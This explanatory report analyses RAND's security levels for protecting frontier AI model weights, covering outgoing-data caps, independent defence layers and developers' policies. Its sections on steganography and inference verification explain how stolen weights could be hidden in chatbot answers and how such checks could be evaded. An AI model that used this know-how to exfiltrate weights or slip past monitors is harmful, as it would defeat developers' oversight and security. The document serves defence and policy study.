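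Training remains the difficult part. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could also serve as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training. Moving such a model there would protect it from then on, but it would already have spent months on less secure machines, and the developer might not know whether anyone had copied the weights.

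## Limits on outgoing data and independent layers of defence

From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmarks limit how much data can leave the environment that holds the weights. They also require two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Both measures matter most once an attacker has defeated another part of the system.

### The caps from SL3 to SL5

Output limits suit model weights because the weights are large. A thief can send a stolen password over even the slowest connection in an instant, but sending a terabyte over a dial-up modem would take about four and a half years. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times, though this delay protects less against a thief who wants the weights for building weapons.

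The table applies RAND's caps to a 1 TB model. The last column shows how long a theft would take if the thief needed only a tenth of the data.

| Level | What the cap covers | Cap | Allowance for a 1 TB model | Time to remove 1 TB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Researchers who run their own code on the weights (interface B) | Less than 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | Less than 10 GB a year | More than 100 years | More than 10 years |
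| SL4 | All network connections out of the protected setup | About 5 per cent of the weights' size a year | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves the isolated network, including discs and documents | 50 GB a month | 600 GB a year | 20 months | 2 months |

The caps cover more at each higher level but also let more data out, which other rules partly offset. At SL4 the hardware itself must enforce the cap, for example through a cable that can't carry more. At SL5 several people must approve everything that leaves the isolated network. But if an attacker deceives or recruits those people, 50 GB a month is generous. Over a year it adds up to 5 per cent of a 12 TB model and a larger share of a smaller one, so a developer with a smaller model should set a lower limit. RAND presents the SL4 figure as an example and says more research is needed to set it accurately.

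### Quotas for researchers

RAND illustrates the SL3 cap with a server that can send out 400 KB an hour. That is 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35 per cent of a 1 TB model, so a full copy would take about 285 years. The limit would hardly affect someone who reads results on a screen, because it allows about 890 bits a second and RAND estimates that a researcher can't read more than about 100. It would be a serious obstacle for someone who wants to download millions of measurements and analyse them elsewhere.

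RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. These quotas would exceed the cap. One researcher could remove 12 GB a year, which is more than 1 per cent of a 1 TB model, and 50 could remove 600 GB. The total would stay within the cap only if the model took up at least 60 TB or each quota shrank to about 17 MB a month. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an outsider who had taken over many of their accounts could use those quotas at once, and SL3 is supposed to withstand such outsiders.

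### How much a thief really needs

A thief may not have to remove as much data as the stored file contains. Models work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, so a thief could reduce a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. RAND thinks that a portion of such a model, such as 25 per cent, might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, the two reductions would shrink a 1 TB model to about 63 GB.

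RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably smaller. Even a factor of ten may be too optimistic, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

With the tenfold discount, a 1 TB model counts as 100 GB, so its allowance falls to less than 1 GB a year at SL3 and 5 GB a year at SL4. RAND's example of 400 KB an hour would then break the SL3 cap, because it adds up to 3.5 GB a year, or 3.5 per cent of the effective size.

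### What the SL4 cap means for a public service

At SL3 the percentage cap does not apply to customers, who face only a limit on how fast each account can use the model. RAND says that even at 100 tokens a second a theft would probably take months. That estimate is very cautious for a single account, which would need 79 years to receive 1 TB at 4 bytes per token, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need only about a month.

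At SL4, the cap includes the answers that customers receive. An allowance of 50 GB a year is about 1,600 bytes, or 400 tokens, a second. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, the service can answer eight customers at a time. With the tenfold discount, the allowance is slightly too small to serve one customer at that speed.

Large services send out far more than the SL4 allowance. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model also takes up about 1 TB. A reader used published token counts to estimate 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day, and gave the same range for the size of the weights. At 1 TB a day, a company would send out 7,300 times the SL4 allowance.

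A developer could try to get around the cap by dividing the service among several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. RAND allows this, and its wording seems to apply the cap to each setup separately. A company with 7,300 small setups could then send out a total of 1 TB a day. But an attacker who compromised all of them through the same flaw could take a different piece of the weights from each and have the whole model within a day.

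Compression is a better way to reduce the traffic. Ryan Greenblatt proposed one method in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. The developer places copies of a weaker model, whose theft would do little harm, inside and outside the protected environment. Both copies predict the next token of an answer, and the system transmits only the information needed to correct their predictions. Text that the weaker model predicts well takes up almost no space. Greenblatt thought this could plausibly reduce the traffic a hundredfold.

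Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested such methods on real chatbot conversations and sets of exam-style problems. A small model compressed the conversations to 18 per cent of their size, and versions of it adapted to particular subjects reached about 9 per cent. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the large model to shorten its answers first reduced this to about 3 per cent. In the most extreme method, a small model attempts the problem, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its attempt. On the harder problem sets, those ten bits from the large model closed only 7 to 38 per cent of the performance gap between the two models.

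None of these methods would bring a large service within the SL4 cap. If 1 TB of text a day were compressed to 3 per cent of its size, about 11 TB a year would still leave the data centre, 220 times the allowance. Even at 0.06 per cent, the best ratio from the question method, the total would be four times the allowance. A developer who wants to serve millions of people with a 1 TB model therefore has to set a much higher limit than RAND suggests. The missing device at SL5 would not solve this, because RAND places it inside an SL4 setup, where the cap still applies.

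### The dispute over output limits

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some thought it was extremely useful and would hardly restrict legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Part of the disagreement may come from having different users in mind. A researcher who reads a few pages of results an hour needs very little bandwidth, while a public chatbot needs a great deal. Greenblatt estimated how much a company's best model would need. He reasoned that a company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would usually have done better to train a stronger one. He also noted that models process more text than they generate, and that prompts do not have to leave the data centre. He concluded that a model's total lifetime output would probably be at most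 a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and might be about the same size.

A reply in the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* says "a core assumption" of the method is that the amount of outgoing data is comparable to the size of the model's weights. A later estimate that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day casts doubt on this assumption, because that is equivalent to 365 models a year. However, the estimate covers all of OpenAI's text, and its most capable model may produce only a small part of it.

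The criticism that output limits are ineffective is partly right. They do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. An attacker could also secretly run the model on the developer's own machines without taking the weights, which Greenblatt considered less harmful than theft but still a serious danger. Greenblatt, who noted that he was not a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that output limits could cheaply prevent any theft that didn't involve a physical break-in, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

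A limit on outgoing data can be useful even if it is far too high to prevent a theft by itself. One reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights* suggested that a thief who used all of OpenAI's outgoing bandwidth would be noticed, because every request would fail for 24 hours, and the author agreed. A thief who wants to remain hidden can use only a small share of the bandwidth, so the theft takes longer and the security team has more time to discover it. Without a limit, the thief could take everything before anyone had time to react.

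Greenblatt suggested making a slow theft harder still by regularly rearranging the weights in ways that do not change the model's answers. Pieces copied on different days would then not fit together without extra work.

In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed "egress bandwidth controls", meaning controls on outgoing traffic, among its measures against non-state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues also include bandwidth limits in their draft standard for SL5.

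### Checking answers for hidden data

Since a public AI service has to send out large amounts of text, an attacker who controls its servers can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For example, a server could choose between two equally natural words depending on whether the next bit of the stolen data is a 0 or a 1. A filter that checks for odd text would not detect this.

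Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose to detect it by running the model again. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give nearly the same answer each time. The check has three steps:

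1. A server outside the attacker's control records every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the seed should have produced.

The verification server can check every token of a recorded answer in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer again token by token. Checking a modest sample is often enough. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 100,000 messages will include about 1,000 that do.

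Honest answers also differ slightly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In the experiments, rounding left the choice of token open at only about 2 per cent of positions. An attacker can hide a little data at those positions without raising suspicion. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the attacker's choice between them conveys one bit. With two acceptable tokens at one position in 50 and only one elsewhere, the attacker can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if any token from a vocabulary of 100,000 were allowed.

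Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information without detection. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. For a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB a day, the minimum time would rise from about one day to more than 200. The calculation assumes the cleverest possible attacker, so a real one would probably need longer. But it also assumes that the thief needs the full terabyte. With RAND's tenfold discount, the minimum time would fall to about 20 days.

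The rate of false alarms is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as less than 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is 100 times lower. Checking a billion tokens would produce fewer than ten million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. At either rate, the security team would have to combine the results by user, machine or period, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do so.

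The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has no other channel, such as the timing of messages, and cannot alter the records or predict which ones the verifier will check. Specially chosen prompts might also produce more positions where several tokens are acceptable, which would give the attacker more room to hide data. The check detects a theft but can prevent it only if the developer holds back answers until they have passed.

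The assumption most likely to fail is that the verification server is uncompromised. An attacker skilled enough to take over the main servers may also be able to take over this one, which holds another copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest disconnecting it from the network most of the time or running a version of the code from before the break-in. These restrictions are practical because no customer is waiting for the server's results.

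### Independent layers

RAND addresses this danger by requiring independent security layers, which it defines as layers of defence that the security team believes would each remain secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". A verification server that relied on the same administrator accounts as the main servers would not qualify. A cable with a low maximum speed is a much better candidate, because it still limits how fast an attacker can steal data after taking control of every computer.

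The number of layers doubles at each level because the attackers have more zero-days. Two layers at SL3 should protect the weights against an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day. RAND expects attackers to have many zero-days at SL4 and to be able to produce new ones quickly at SL5.

Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if one layer fails, RAND considers the whole system's security to have failed. The other layers might still have kept the weights safe, but a company that accepted such a result at SL3 would be relying on one layer while believing it had two.

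Under this rule, each layer must also be stronger as the number of layers grows. If testers have a 30 per cent chance of defeating each layer, and the results are independent, a system with two layers would pass the test 49 per cent of the time, one with four layers 24 per cent and one with eight 6 per cent.

A real thief, by contrast, has to defeat every layer that protects the chosen route. If each layer fails 30 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of a theft is 0.3 raised to the power of the number of layers. This calculation does not hold if a single event can defeat all the layers together. The next table keeps each layer's overall failure rate at 30 per cent but assumes that part of it comes from such an event.

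| Number of layers | Chance of theft with no shared cause | With a 1 per cent chance of a shared failure | With a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 9% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.007% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If the layers fail independently, going from four to eight makes a theft more than 100 times less likely. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a shared cause defeats every layer at once, the same change reduces the risk only from 5.5 to 5.0 per cent. In that case, the developer would gain far more by removing the shared cause than by adding a ninth layer.

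Two layers can meet RAND's definition of independence and still fail from the same cause. Suppose that they run on separate machines with the same type of processor. Each could survive the other's failure, but one flaw in the processor could defeat both. An administrator with access to both machines would create the same weakness. To avoid this weakness when monitoring outgoing data, Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable between several monitoring systems and building some of them with hardware from a different manufacturing process, so that one hidden backdoor could not disable them all.

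The number of layers is also a poor measure of security unless they protect the same route. Armed guards and an output limit are independent, but a thief who steals a drive faces only the guards, and one who copies the weights over the network faces only the output limit. RAND doesn't say whether all eight layers at SL5 must cover every route, or which measures count as a layer, so a developer could reach eight by counting parts of one measure as separate layers. Anyone reviewing a claim of eight layers should ask which ones a thief would meet on each route, and whether one supplier, administrator or software flaw could defeat several of them.

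## How developers and policymakers came to use the levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's levels in their current safety policies, but neither company promises unconditionally to reach one. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels "in line with the corresponding level in the RAND model weight security framework". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that two kinds of very capable model would probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". The companies took about three years to arrive at this wording.

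| Date | Event | Connection with RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first policy | It promises a fuller list of security measures after RAND's report |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 | RAND's final report is still 13 days away |
| 30 May 2024 | RAND publishes its final report | It defines SL1 to SL5 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes plans for stronger security | It lists 17 kinds of control and does not name RAND |
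| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 | It separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.1 | It replaces SL2 with a stricter "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks |
| July 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.4 | It recommends SL4 to the industry in two cases |
| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met one of its thresholds | This is one of the two cases |

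*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed these two developers and ten others that published such policies after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording of these two policies is not evidence of what the other ten contain.

### The first policies

Anthropic uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). In its first policy, the company promised a more comprehensive list of the security measures for ASL-3 once the RAND report was out. After the policy's first major revision, in October 2024, a critic complained that this list had never appeared.

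That month Anthropic did publish a non-binding description of 17 kinds of control that it planned for ASL-3. The description would be hard to match to a single RAND level. Cutting off devices that miss important updates resembles a measure RAND placed at SL2, giving researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights resembles one at SL3, and allowing only approved software on every employee's device resembles one at SL4. These similarities are weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed from RAND, since most of the measures were known good practice.

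The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came too early to cite RAND's finished report. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the framework to 17 May 2024. Version 2.0, in February 2025, was the next that could cite the report. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, the versions before 3.1 recommended RAND's SL2 for misuse risks.

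### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind defines capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. For each threshold, it recommends a minimum security level that the whole field should apply. For example, it recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

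Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, a level it defined itself, for models that help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. This addresses a weakness in the order of RAND's levels, which lets a company complete SL2 before it defends against malicious staff. Google DeepMind's examples of added measures include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers.

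Google DeepMind mentions measures to stop one person from reaching sensitive systems alone, and to keep data from leaving, only at SL3. Level 2+ therefore includes some of the staff vetting and testing from RAND's SL3 but leaves the tightest access controls for later. Those controls probably take up the most researcher time. For cyberattack capabilities, the company cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to go higher.

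Google DeepMind's argument about weapons uses RAND's categories of attacker. The people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources, and it considers them "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat at the level of OC3 groups". The argument holds only if the people who misuse the weights also have to steal them. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and a poorly funded group could then get a copy. AI agents have also made it less safe to assume that such groups remain below OC3.

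Google DeepMind may go ahead with a model even if its security falls short of the recommendation. The company's policy allows it to "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities. If three developers had equally capable models and all protected them at SL2 when the recommendation was SL3, each could point to the other two and conclude that SL2 is enough.

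A reasonable argument for this exception is that one developer's better security prevents little harm if a thief can get an equally capable model from a careless competitor. Google DeepMind says its recommendations will have limited value unless the entire field follows them. But Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. The exception would be easier to defend if it applied only when a comparable model was already freely available, because a competitor's weak security doesn't mean anyone has stolen its weights.

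### Anthropic's recommendation of SL4

Anthropic lists capability thresholds in a table, with one column for its own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry column, for two thresholds. One covers models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The other covers models that automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including those working on AI.

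Anthropic's own plans for the research threshold include experimental projects to find much stronger defences against the best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic does not name a RAND level in these plans.

Anthropic explains the division as a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build better defences while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a RAND security level as an example of the mitigations this reasoning affects. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Anthropic thus used RAND's scale to describe what the industry needs and to explain why it would not promise this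 on its own.

The argument is stronger for some threats than for others. A developer that loses time to a less careful competitor may well lose influence over how the technology develops. But if only one company has a model that can design new biological weapons, that company's security largely determines whether someone can steal it. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by committing to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its competitors at that threshold can make such an argument, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk.

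SL4 does not appear directly in either commitment, and even in the recommendation it is an estimate, because the necessary security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside "a credible governance regime". Anthropic says that participants in such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. RAND grades an operation by its capacity, but Anthropic would also consider whether the attacker had accepted enforceable safety rules when choosing a level. A developer might need less than SL4 if the most capable states all joined, but SL4 might not be enough if one of them stayed outside, because that state could mount an OC5 operation.

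The research threshold became a practical matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

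Anthropic has therefore reached the point at which it says a frontier developer would probably need SL4. Its policy still treats SL4 as a recommendation, not a commitment, unless one of the conditions about competitors also applies. Because Anthropic made the determination before the expected models existed, it has some time to prepare, and it may need a lot given how much SL4 requires.

### European and American rules

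In Europe, the scale appears in a sample policy by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The sample, METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, and real developers may copy it but don't have to follow it. It calls for "security mitigations meeting at least RAND SL3". This requirement probably comes from the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, since METR based an early edition of the sample on that draft. A new edition, issued in August 2025, draws mainly on the final Code.

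The EU published the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* in July 2025. One of its general principles is that signatories will often have to "adopt at least the state of the art" to deal with systemic risks. A developer could cite RAND's levels as evidence of what good security looks like, but the principle does not set a level. Because the state of the art advances, a fixed list from 2024 might satisfy the principle less well over time.

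California's law SB 53 could give RAND's levels some indirect legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and, according to Stelling and colleagues, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A developer that firmly committed to SL3 in its framework and then ignored that commitment might therefore break the law, even though the law does not mention SL3.

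This could matter more for Google DeepMind than for Anthropic. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google DeepMind apparently has not. But Google DeepMind only recommends levels and allows itself to accept other security as adequate, so a regulator would struggle to prove a violation. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

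The US National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, addresses the same threats. According to AGORA's summaries, Section 1513 tells the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the department's AI systems (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), and Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to publish guidance on defending against theft and sabotage by states (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). Neither summary mentions RAND's levels.

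The Pentagon's framework will eventually bind companies, because the department must build it into its procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If officials chose to use RAND's levels in the framework, a contractor could lose work by not meeting the required level. The act's emphasis on weighing costs against benefits would favour different requirements for different systems. RAND's graded scale could provide these, but the department could also write its own scale.

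RAND itself has proposed ways to regulate AI security without making the five levels their basis. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and derived four options:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to follow security standards, with inspections and penalties.
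- The government could buy AI only from developers it has authorised.
- The industry could set up its own certification scheme.
- Companies could continue to regulate themselves, with more help from the government.

The summary of that report does not name SL1 to SL5 under any of the options. For the strictest option, it proposes requirements informed by NIST standards, if NIST develops them, with goals for protection against states. For government purchases, it suggests three tiers called High, Medium and Low. Henry Alexander Bradley helped write both RAND reports, and Nevo and Bar-On advised on the second, so people who knew the levels well evidently did not think a regulator had to start from them.

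### Why this scale spread

When RAND's report came out, developers had begun to publish safety policies, but with little detail about security. The Seoul summit, held the same month, led more developers to publish safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 promise is direct evidence that at least one developer expected the report to help supply the missing detail.

A wish for more detail does not fully explain why companies adopted RAND's levels, because their policies use the levels' names and omit most of the detail. If companies had mainly wanted detail, their policies should have cited some of RAND's 164 measures. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's goals but not to its lists of measures. For future models, Anthropic has abandoned detailed lists, which it now finds "overly rigid", and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

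The evidence fits better with a need for short labels. Anthropic can write "RAND SL4" instead of a paragraph describing the attackers it has in mind. Google DeepMind uses "OC3" in the same way when it explains why 2+ is enough. The labels also help outsiders follow a company's decisions. The GovAI commentator could describe Google DeepMind's policy change as a step up from SL2 without seeing the company's systems.

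This advantage disappears if companies define their own levels. RAND's report doesn't define "2+", and Google DeepMind says only what the additional measures "may include", so another developer could use the same label for different measures. Google DeepMind had a good reason to add insider protection, but readers now learn less from the label than they would from "SL2" or "SL3".

RAND's expert contributors may also have made the scale easier to accept. They included senior security staff from the companies that later used it, and any who commented on the project would have had a chance to object before the levels became public. Neither company gives this as a reason for using the scale. Even with these contributors, the scale might have gone unused if its categories had been hard to explain.

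Google DeepMind gives its reason for using the framework in a footnote about models that accelerate AI research. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the framework for "this case" but calls it "the most useful reference in this area". This supports the view that the scale spread partly because it had no close alternative, since no older security scale dealt with anything like model weights.

The nearest rival was probably Anthropic's own scale, but other companies might prefer an outside one because Anthropic can change its definitions. In May 2025 it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that dangerous users were more likely to get around its safeguards than to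 obtain stolen weights. That may be a sensible judgement about its own risks, but it would also have changed the standard for any competitor that had adopted ASL-3. RAND's SL3 still includes an insider with a senior researcher's access.

### Treating the scale as a standard

Google DeepMind repeats RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a standard in the footnote explaining its use of the levels. But once a policy recommends SL3 for a model, readers will ask whether the model meets that level, as they would with a formal standard.

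Some observers welcome such stricter requirements. The GovAI commentator considers 2+ especially valuable because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk for AI companies, but complains mainly that outsiders still have too little influence. Google DeepMind says it may involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't specify when it would do so or what information they would receive.

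Anthropic's objection to fixed lists is partly convincing. A list written years in advance may require measures that no longer help, or miss an attack that has since become cheap, as RAND's deadlines for software updates show. Requiring an argument instead of a list gives a developer room to adapt. But Anthropic concedes that people may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Unless they do, it is harder to check whether a developer has argued well than whether it has followed a list.

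Stelling and colleagues worry more about vagueness than rigidity. They scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A policy that combined the companies' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague policy may still have excellent security. They also predate the 2026 versions of both policies. But vague wording prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do, and a precise label such as SL3 does not help much if the policy only recommends that level.

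The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied had four elements: security requirements, an institution with authority and expertise, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. RAND's levels can supply part of the security requirements. At Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the other three still depend largely on the developer, which decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its protection is good enough. Anthropic has promised an outside review when a risk report covers a model past its research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewer may criticise the company's reasoning in public, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed.

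## What it means to say that a developer is at a level

A developer that claims to be at SL3 may mean one of two things. On the *goal reading*, the system holding its weights would probably stop OC3 operations, such as those by crime syndicates and insiders. On the *benchmark reading*, the system has the measures RAND lists for SL3. Google DeepMind's policy uses the goal reading, because it refers to what RAND's levels should achieve rather than to the lists of measures. An inspector with a checklist would use the benchmark reading and could reach a different conclusion about the same company.

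RAND describes each benchmark as an estimate of the "minimum requirements" of a system that meets the goal. A company that has all the SL3 measures may still need others, so having them all is good evidence that its system can stop the attackers, but not proof. If the estimates are right, a company that lacks the SL3 measures will miss the goal. But RAND accepts that a company may achieve "similar goals in a slightly different way", so a missing measure doesn't prove that the system can't stop the attackers.

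### What outsiders can check

Under the goal reading, a developer's level depends on what would happen if someone attacked, and outsiders have few ways to test that. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence, because capable attackers may not have tried or may have succeeded without anyone noticing. A commissioned attack can show that a system misses the goal. For example, if ten professionals copy the weights after several months of work, the system is not at SL3. If they fail, the developer has learned only about the methods they tried, and hired testers can't lawfully threaten an engineer's family, as a criminal gang might.

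The benchmark reading is easier to check, but mainly for someone inside the company. Anyone can see whether a developer pays outsiders for reporting flaws, which is one of the SL2 measures, but outsiders can't see how many accounts can access the weights, who holds the decryption keys or whether two supposedly independent layers share an administrator. Even an inspector with full access has to use judgement. The SL3 list includes "effective honeypots", which are decoy systems that attract intruders, and two inspectors could disagree about whether the same decoy is effective.

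Published safety policies do little to fill this gap. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies made no commitment to involve internal auditors, even though a commitment of any quality would have earned points. They recommend pairing each measurable sign of danger with a measurable threshold for the safeguards. SL3 could serve as such a threshold on the benchmark reading, but on the goal reading a developer would first have to find something to measure.

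### Three hard cases

A company could follow the lists up to SL3 except that it has forgotten one copy of the weights on an old research server. It could then report that it has completed 99 per cent of the lists' 106 measures. On the goal reading, it would still be far from SL3, because even an amateur might exploit the copy.

On the benchmark reading, whether the company passes depends on whether the inspector checks procedures or results. An inspector would pass the company after confirming that it bans extra copies and searches for them, but would fail it after finding the server that holds the forgotten copy. Nobody could direct the inspector to that copy, because everyone has forgotten it.

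RAND documents a similar oversight at LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had existed for more than two years.

Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose attackers can try five routes to the weights, four with a 1 per cent chance of success and one with a 30 per cent chance. If the results are independent and the attackers try all five, they have a 33 per cent chance of getting the weights. Halving the risk on each of the four 1 per cent routes lowers this only to 31 per cent. Reducing the risk on the fifth route to 1 per cent instead lowers it to 5 per cent.

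On the goal reading, a system is only as secure as the weakest route that the attackers in question can use. RAND treats side-channel attacks as infeasible for attackers up to OC3, so a company that has done nothing to prevent them can still be at SL3, though not at SL4.

A harder case is a company whose data centre has all the guards, isolation and specialised hardware of SL4, but whose personnel measures meet only SL2. Those measures include training and fake phishing emails, but not background checks, which start at SL3. Since each benchmark includes all the measures below it, the company is at SL2 on the benchmark reading.

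On the goal reading, the building makes up for some of the missing vetting. A bribed researcher would still have to get the weights past hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request and a cap on outgoing data. This is consistent with RAND's warning, because those obstacles are on the researcher's own route to the weights. The system might therefore stop a disgruntled researcher or a syndicate that recruits one, as SL3 requires.

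An intelligence service could choose its recruits more carefully, for example by placing someone among the technicians who maintain the machines. RAND's experts gave an OC4 operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress by placing a job candidate at an average company. With SL2 vetting, this company would be little better than average at spotting such a candidate, so it is hard to rate it at SL4. SL3 happens to be halfway between the building's level and the vetting's, but averaging is the wrong method, because if the same staff could copy files freely, the company would be at SL2 however good its guards were.

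The third case is a company that protects its weights by means other than those on the list. SL3 requires people to monitor sensitive interactions with the weights continuously. Suppose the company gives this job to an AI system that reads every log entry. A strict inspector would record a missing measure, but on the goal reading the company may still be at SL3 if the AI catches at least as much as people would.

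The company could support its case by planting 200 staged violations in the logs. If the AI found 190 and human reviewers found 150, the result would favour the AI, unless the ten it missed were all of one kind that an intruder could learn to imitate. Whoever judges whether the AI can replace the reviewers therefore needs to see which violations it missed as well as the totals.

### Whether the measures achieve the goal

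Confidence in a list of security measures depends largely on how far the experts agreed, because RAND did not build a benchmark system and attack it. The experts disagreed little about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and some would have added or removed a few measures. These disagreements were small and went in both directions, so the SL3 list is probably a fair summary of what specialists expected in 2024.

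The experts held incompatible views about stopping the most capable attackers. If the most optimistic are right that the SL3 measures stop every attacker, a company that completes the SL3 list has also met the goal of SL5. If the most pessimistic are right that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, a company could complete the SL5 list and still miss that goal. The two groups could therefore agree on which measures a company had taken but disagree about which attackers it could stop.

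The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND does not break down this disagreement by the experts' backgrounds. More than half of them were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and it would be useful to know whether the doubts about these measures came mainly from people whose employers would have to adopt them.

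The dispute over how many people may have access to the weights also affects what a rating means. A company where 90 people can run their own code on the weights would be within RAND's cap for SL3, but the experts who wanted to cut the cap to the low tens would say its weights were not secure. Experts who opposed the cut called it unnecessary for security, infeasible for a company to manage, or unjustified because the benefit would not be worth the burden.

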